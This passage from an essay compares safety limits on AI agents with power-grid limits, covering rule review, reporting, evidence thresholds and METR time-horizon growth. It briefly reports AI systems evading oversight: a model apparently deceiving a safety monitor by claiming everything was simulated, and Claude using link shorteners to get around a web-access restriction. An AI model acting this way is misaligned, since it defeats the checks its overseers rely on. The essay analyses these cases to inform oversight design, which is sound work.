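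Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* takes a similar position. It requires models to fail a task rather than work around a rule, so the hospital's agent could not order 200 vials from one supplier and 50 from another. The company released the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft, and planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027.

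The weakness of fixed limits is that people have to notice when one goes out of date. Failing a task also does harm unless the task can wait or somebody else can do it. A hospital can wait a week for a draft newsletter but not for its patients' pain relief.

Microsoft wants its own staff to be able to change rules quickly. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the company reworked its internal AI standard so that requirements could adapt more easily to new capabilities and uses. Holding models to strict rules while letting the people who write those rules change them works well, as long as those people find out which rules need changing.

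### Reporting without acting

An agent can help with that because, unlike a relay, it can report that its limit may be outdated. The hospital's agent can report that weekly use has risen by 39% and ask whether the limit still makes sense. It keeps obeying the limit in the meantime, so a mistaken report wastes only the time someone spends reading it.

If 1,000 agents each send one report a week, though, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each, checking them would take 250 hours a week, more than six full-time jobs. Reviewers who fall behind may approve requests without checking them, or rely on the agent's own account, as the safety monitor did when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. In the hospital, the pharmacist should compare the storeroom's records with the patients' prescriptions, which the agent did not write.

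Reporting also can't help when a decision must be made within seconds. For example, when a road suddenly gets wet, there is no time to get a longer following distance approved for a self-driving car.

### When tightening is the dangerous direction

Tightening limits automatically seems reasonable. A car that mistakenly leaves too much space usually loses only a little time. Australia's grid operator, AEMO, also permits less wind and solar output in South Australia when fewer of the machines that support the voltage are working.

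But a stricter limit on one action can make another kind of harm more likely. The hospital's agent might suspect theft and cut its orders to 100 vials a week. If the real cause is the new ward, patients go short after two weeks, whereas under a fixed limit the supply would have lasted six. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the truck behind may hit it. A sensitive setting on Britain's loss-of-mains relays looked cautious for each generator but made a national power cut more likely.

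Automatic tightening can also leave limits too strict for long periods. If a false alarm tightens a limit every eight weeks and each review takes four weeks, the limit is unnecessarily tight half the time. People therefore need to decide in advance, for each limit, whether there is a safe direction and how far the agent may move the limit that way. The painkiller limit has no safe direction, so the agent should report the problem and leave the limit unchanged.

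### Full self-revision

Tomashevskiy's driving agents, which recalculate their own limits to serve a fixed goal, are the best argument for giving agents more freedom. This approach suits physical tasks where conditions change quickly and the agent can measure the result. But it relies on accurate estimates of those conditions, and the hospital's agent can't tell whether it is seeing the effects of a new ward or of a theft.

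Anthropic has taken a more moderate position by explaining the purposes of rules so that its models can use judgment in unanticipated situations. This gives the models less freedom than letting them rewrite the rules.

Current models may also be relatively weak at judging whether a rule still serves its purpose. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment by METR. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither test involved safety rules, but both tasks are closer to judging a rule than writing code is.

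An agent can have some of this flexibility without setting its own limits. People can approve several limits in advance, each for a different condition, as AEMO does in South Australia. The hospital could approve a limit of 200 vials normally and 280 once the head of surgery confirms that the new ward is open. The agent could then switch limits immediately, but it could not write the confirmation itself.

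For most agents, combining approved alternatives with reporting looks better than any of the four arrangements alone. The alternatives cover changes that people foresaw, and reports cover the others. Self-revision is easier to justify when a decision can't wait, the agent can measure the relevant condition directly, and people have set a range that it cannot leave.

### How much evidence is enough?

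The evidence needed to loosen a limit depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the limit is out of date, K the harm from keeping it if it is, and M the harm from loosening it if it is still valid. Loosening is better on average if

p × K > (1 − p) × M

which is the same as

p > M / (K + M)

If wrongly loosening the limit would be nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, people should be at least 90% sure that it is out of date before loosening it. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, being more than 50% sure is enough.

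This requirement is lower if the change can be reversed. Suppose M is nine times K, but the hospital would notice the mistake and restore the old limit in a tenth of the time. M then falls to 0.9 × K, and the required probability falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Some mistakes can't be reversed this way. For example, a company can quickly withdraw an agent's permission to send customer records, but it can't recall records the agent has already sent.

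The formula doesn't specify who should estimate p. An agent that wants to finish its task may overestimate the chance that the limit is out of date, so the estimate should come from somebody who gains nothing from loosening it. Britain followed this principle with its power grid. The operator proposed the new inertia limit, but the regulator had to approve it and commissioned an outside review.

### Practices that could carry over from grids

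The people who write a limit should record the assumptions behind it. For the hospital, the record might read: "At most 200 vials a week, because normal use is about 180. Tell the pharmacist if use exceeds 190 for two weeks in a row." A new pharmacist would then know what would make the limit wrong. German engineers could have written a similar note about how much solar power could safely disconnect at the same 50.2 Hz threshold.

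Monitoring has to cover the assumption behind a limit as well as the limit itself. Britain was meeting its inertia minimum just before the 2019 power cut, so a monitor that checked only the minimum would have found nothing wrong. An AI agent's record can likewise show no violations even though its limits are out of date. A company that lets its agent share everything in a folder should also check what people put in the folder.

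A review date helps with assumptions that nobody thought to monitor. Britain's grid operator, for example, normally reviews its frequency policy every year. Permissions can often expire automatically on the review date, because the agent only loses some usefulness until somebody renews them. A prohibition should stay in force until somebody decides to remove it, since letting it expire would end the protection it provides.

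One limit may also depend on another. Frequency falls faster when inertia is lower, so when Ofgem approved Britain's new minimum for inertia, it also considered a separate reserve that switches on at 49.65 Hz. The operator was confident that its combined reserves could still bring the frequency back to 49.5 Hz within a minute, as the law requires. Similarly, before the hospital raises its order limit, somebody should check that the locked cabinet can hold the extra vials.

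Changing limits in stages is easier with software than with power stations. A company could give 5% of its agents a new limit and restore the old one within minutes if something went wrong, whereas Britain's relay program involved thousands of separate sites. Agents also produce evidence faster. If one task in 1,000 caused harm, the chance of 3,000 harmless tasks in a row would be about 5%. A company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day could therefore rule out that rate with 95% confidence after three days without harm. Ruling out a rate of one power cut every 30 years with the same confidence would take about 90 years without a power cut.

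This works only if the 3,000 tasks resemble the ones that come later. They provide little evidence about rare situations they didn't include, or about an attacker who waits until the trial ends. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a flaw that the trial missed could appear in every agent at once, much as Germany's solar plants would all have disconnected at the same frequency.

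### Where the comparison with grids breaks down

Engineers can calculate an inertia limit, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the inputs or the model, but no formula turns a rule like "do not reveal private information" into a number. The grid comparison therefore suits numerical limits on spending, order size and following distance better than it suits rules about honesty or privacy.

Grids also tend to change slowly. Germany's rule took about six years to become dangerous, while an engineer can make an agent's permission dangerous in a few seconds by copying real customer data into a test database. A yearly review would catch the German problem but do little for the database, which needs a check whenever its data change.

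Grid operators and regulators publish detailed accounts of failures, so engineers elsewhere can learn from them. Still, some respondents to Ofgem's consultation wanted Britain's operator to be more open about incidents, and the outside review urged it to learn from the Iberian blackout. AI companies have also published useful investigations, but outsiders often depend on what a company chooses to release. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes Anthropic for making METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That report was not about an incident, but it shows how much a company can control what evidence outsiders see.

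The largest difference between grid equipment and an agent is that the equipment doesn't reason about its rules. A relay set to 0.125 Hz per second never looks for a way to keep its generator running, whereas Claude has used link shorteners to get around a restriction on web access. An agent may therefore try to get around an outdated limit, and a habit of getting around bad rules may carry over to good ones.

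However, the people who own grid equipment do reason about rules. Some solar farm owners in Texas complied with the standard only on paper, and many British generator owners were slow to change their relays. Experience with these owners may be a better guide to AI agents than experience with their equipment. In Texas and elsewhere in the United States, regulators eventually moved from checking documents to requiring plants to perform properly during a real disturbance. This suggests testing how agents act under a rule rather than whether they can recite it.

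### Comparing the speeds

The British operator began consulting on its lower inertia limit on 3 March 2025, and the regulator approved it 14.8 months later, on 28 May 2026. AI capabilities grow quickly by comparison. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software.

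doublings = 14.8 / 3.6 ≈ 4.1

growth = 2^4.1 ≈ 17

If the best model could complete half of one-hour tasks when the consultation began, a model could complete half of 17-hour tasks by the time of the approval.

Other grid decisions took much less time, as the table shows.

| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's revision of its voltage procedure after the 2025 blackout | 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
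| Average interval between versions of AEMO's limits | 8 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Approval of Britain's lower inertia limit | 14.8 months | 4.1 | 17 times |
| The same approval plus the ten-week minimum trial at 110 GVA.s | 17.1 months | 4.8 | 27 times |

Britain took 15 months to make one difficult decision to loosen a limit, and that time included two consultations, a refusal and a new submission. AEMO's record shows that an operator can revise safety limits about twice in each doubling period if it has staff and studies ready.

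The estimate of 17 times is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the growth between 13 and 24 times. METR's own endpoints imply somewhat slower growth, of 11 or 12 times during the approval. The best models' time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, or one doubling every 4.2 months. METR used newer and harder tasks for the later figure, so the two are not strictly comparable.

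Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance on benchmarks also differs from performance at work. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained those estimates by converting scores from a separate capability index, which critics have questioned, but only a very large conversion error could close the gap.

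Even perfect measurements of time horizons wouldn't show how fast safety limits go out of date, because only some limits depend on how long a task the agent can complete. A rule against sending customer records to strangers doesn't, so it may remain valid however many times the horizon doubles. But suppose a company lets an agent work overnight without supervision because a serious cyberattack would take a skilled person 15 hours and the agent usually fails at tasks longer than two hours. At METR's rate, the agent's horizon would pass 15 hours in about ten and a half months, before a process as slow as Britain's could finish.

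Limits of this type need to be reviewed when measured ability changes, not on fixed dates. If Microsoft's revised code stayed the same throughout 2027 and the trend continued, time horizons would grow about tenfold while it was in force. Each time tests show that the horizon has doubled, the company could instead reexamine any rule that assumes a model can't do something.
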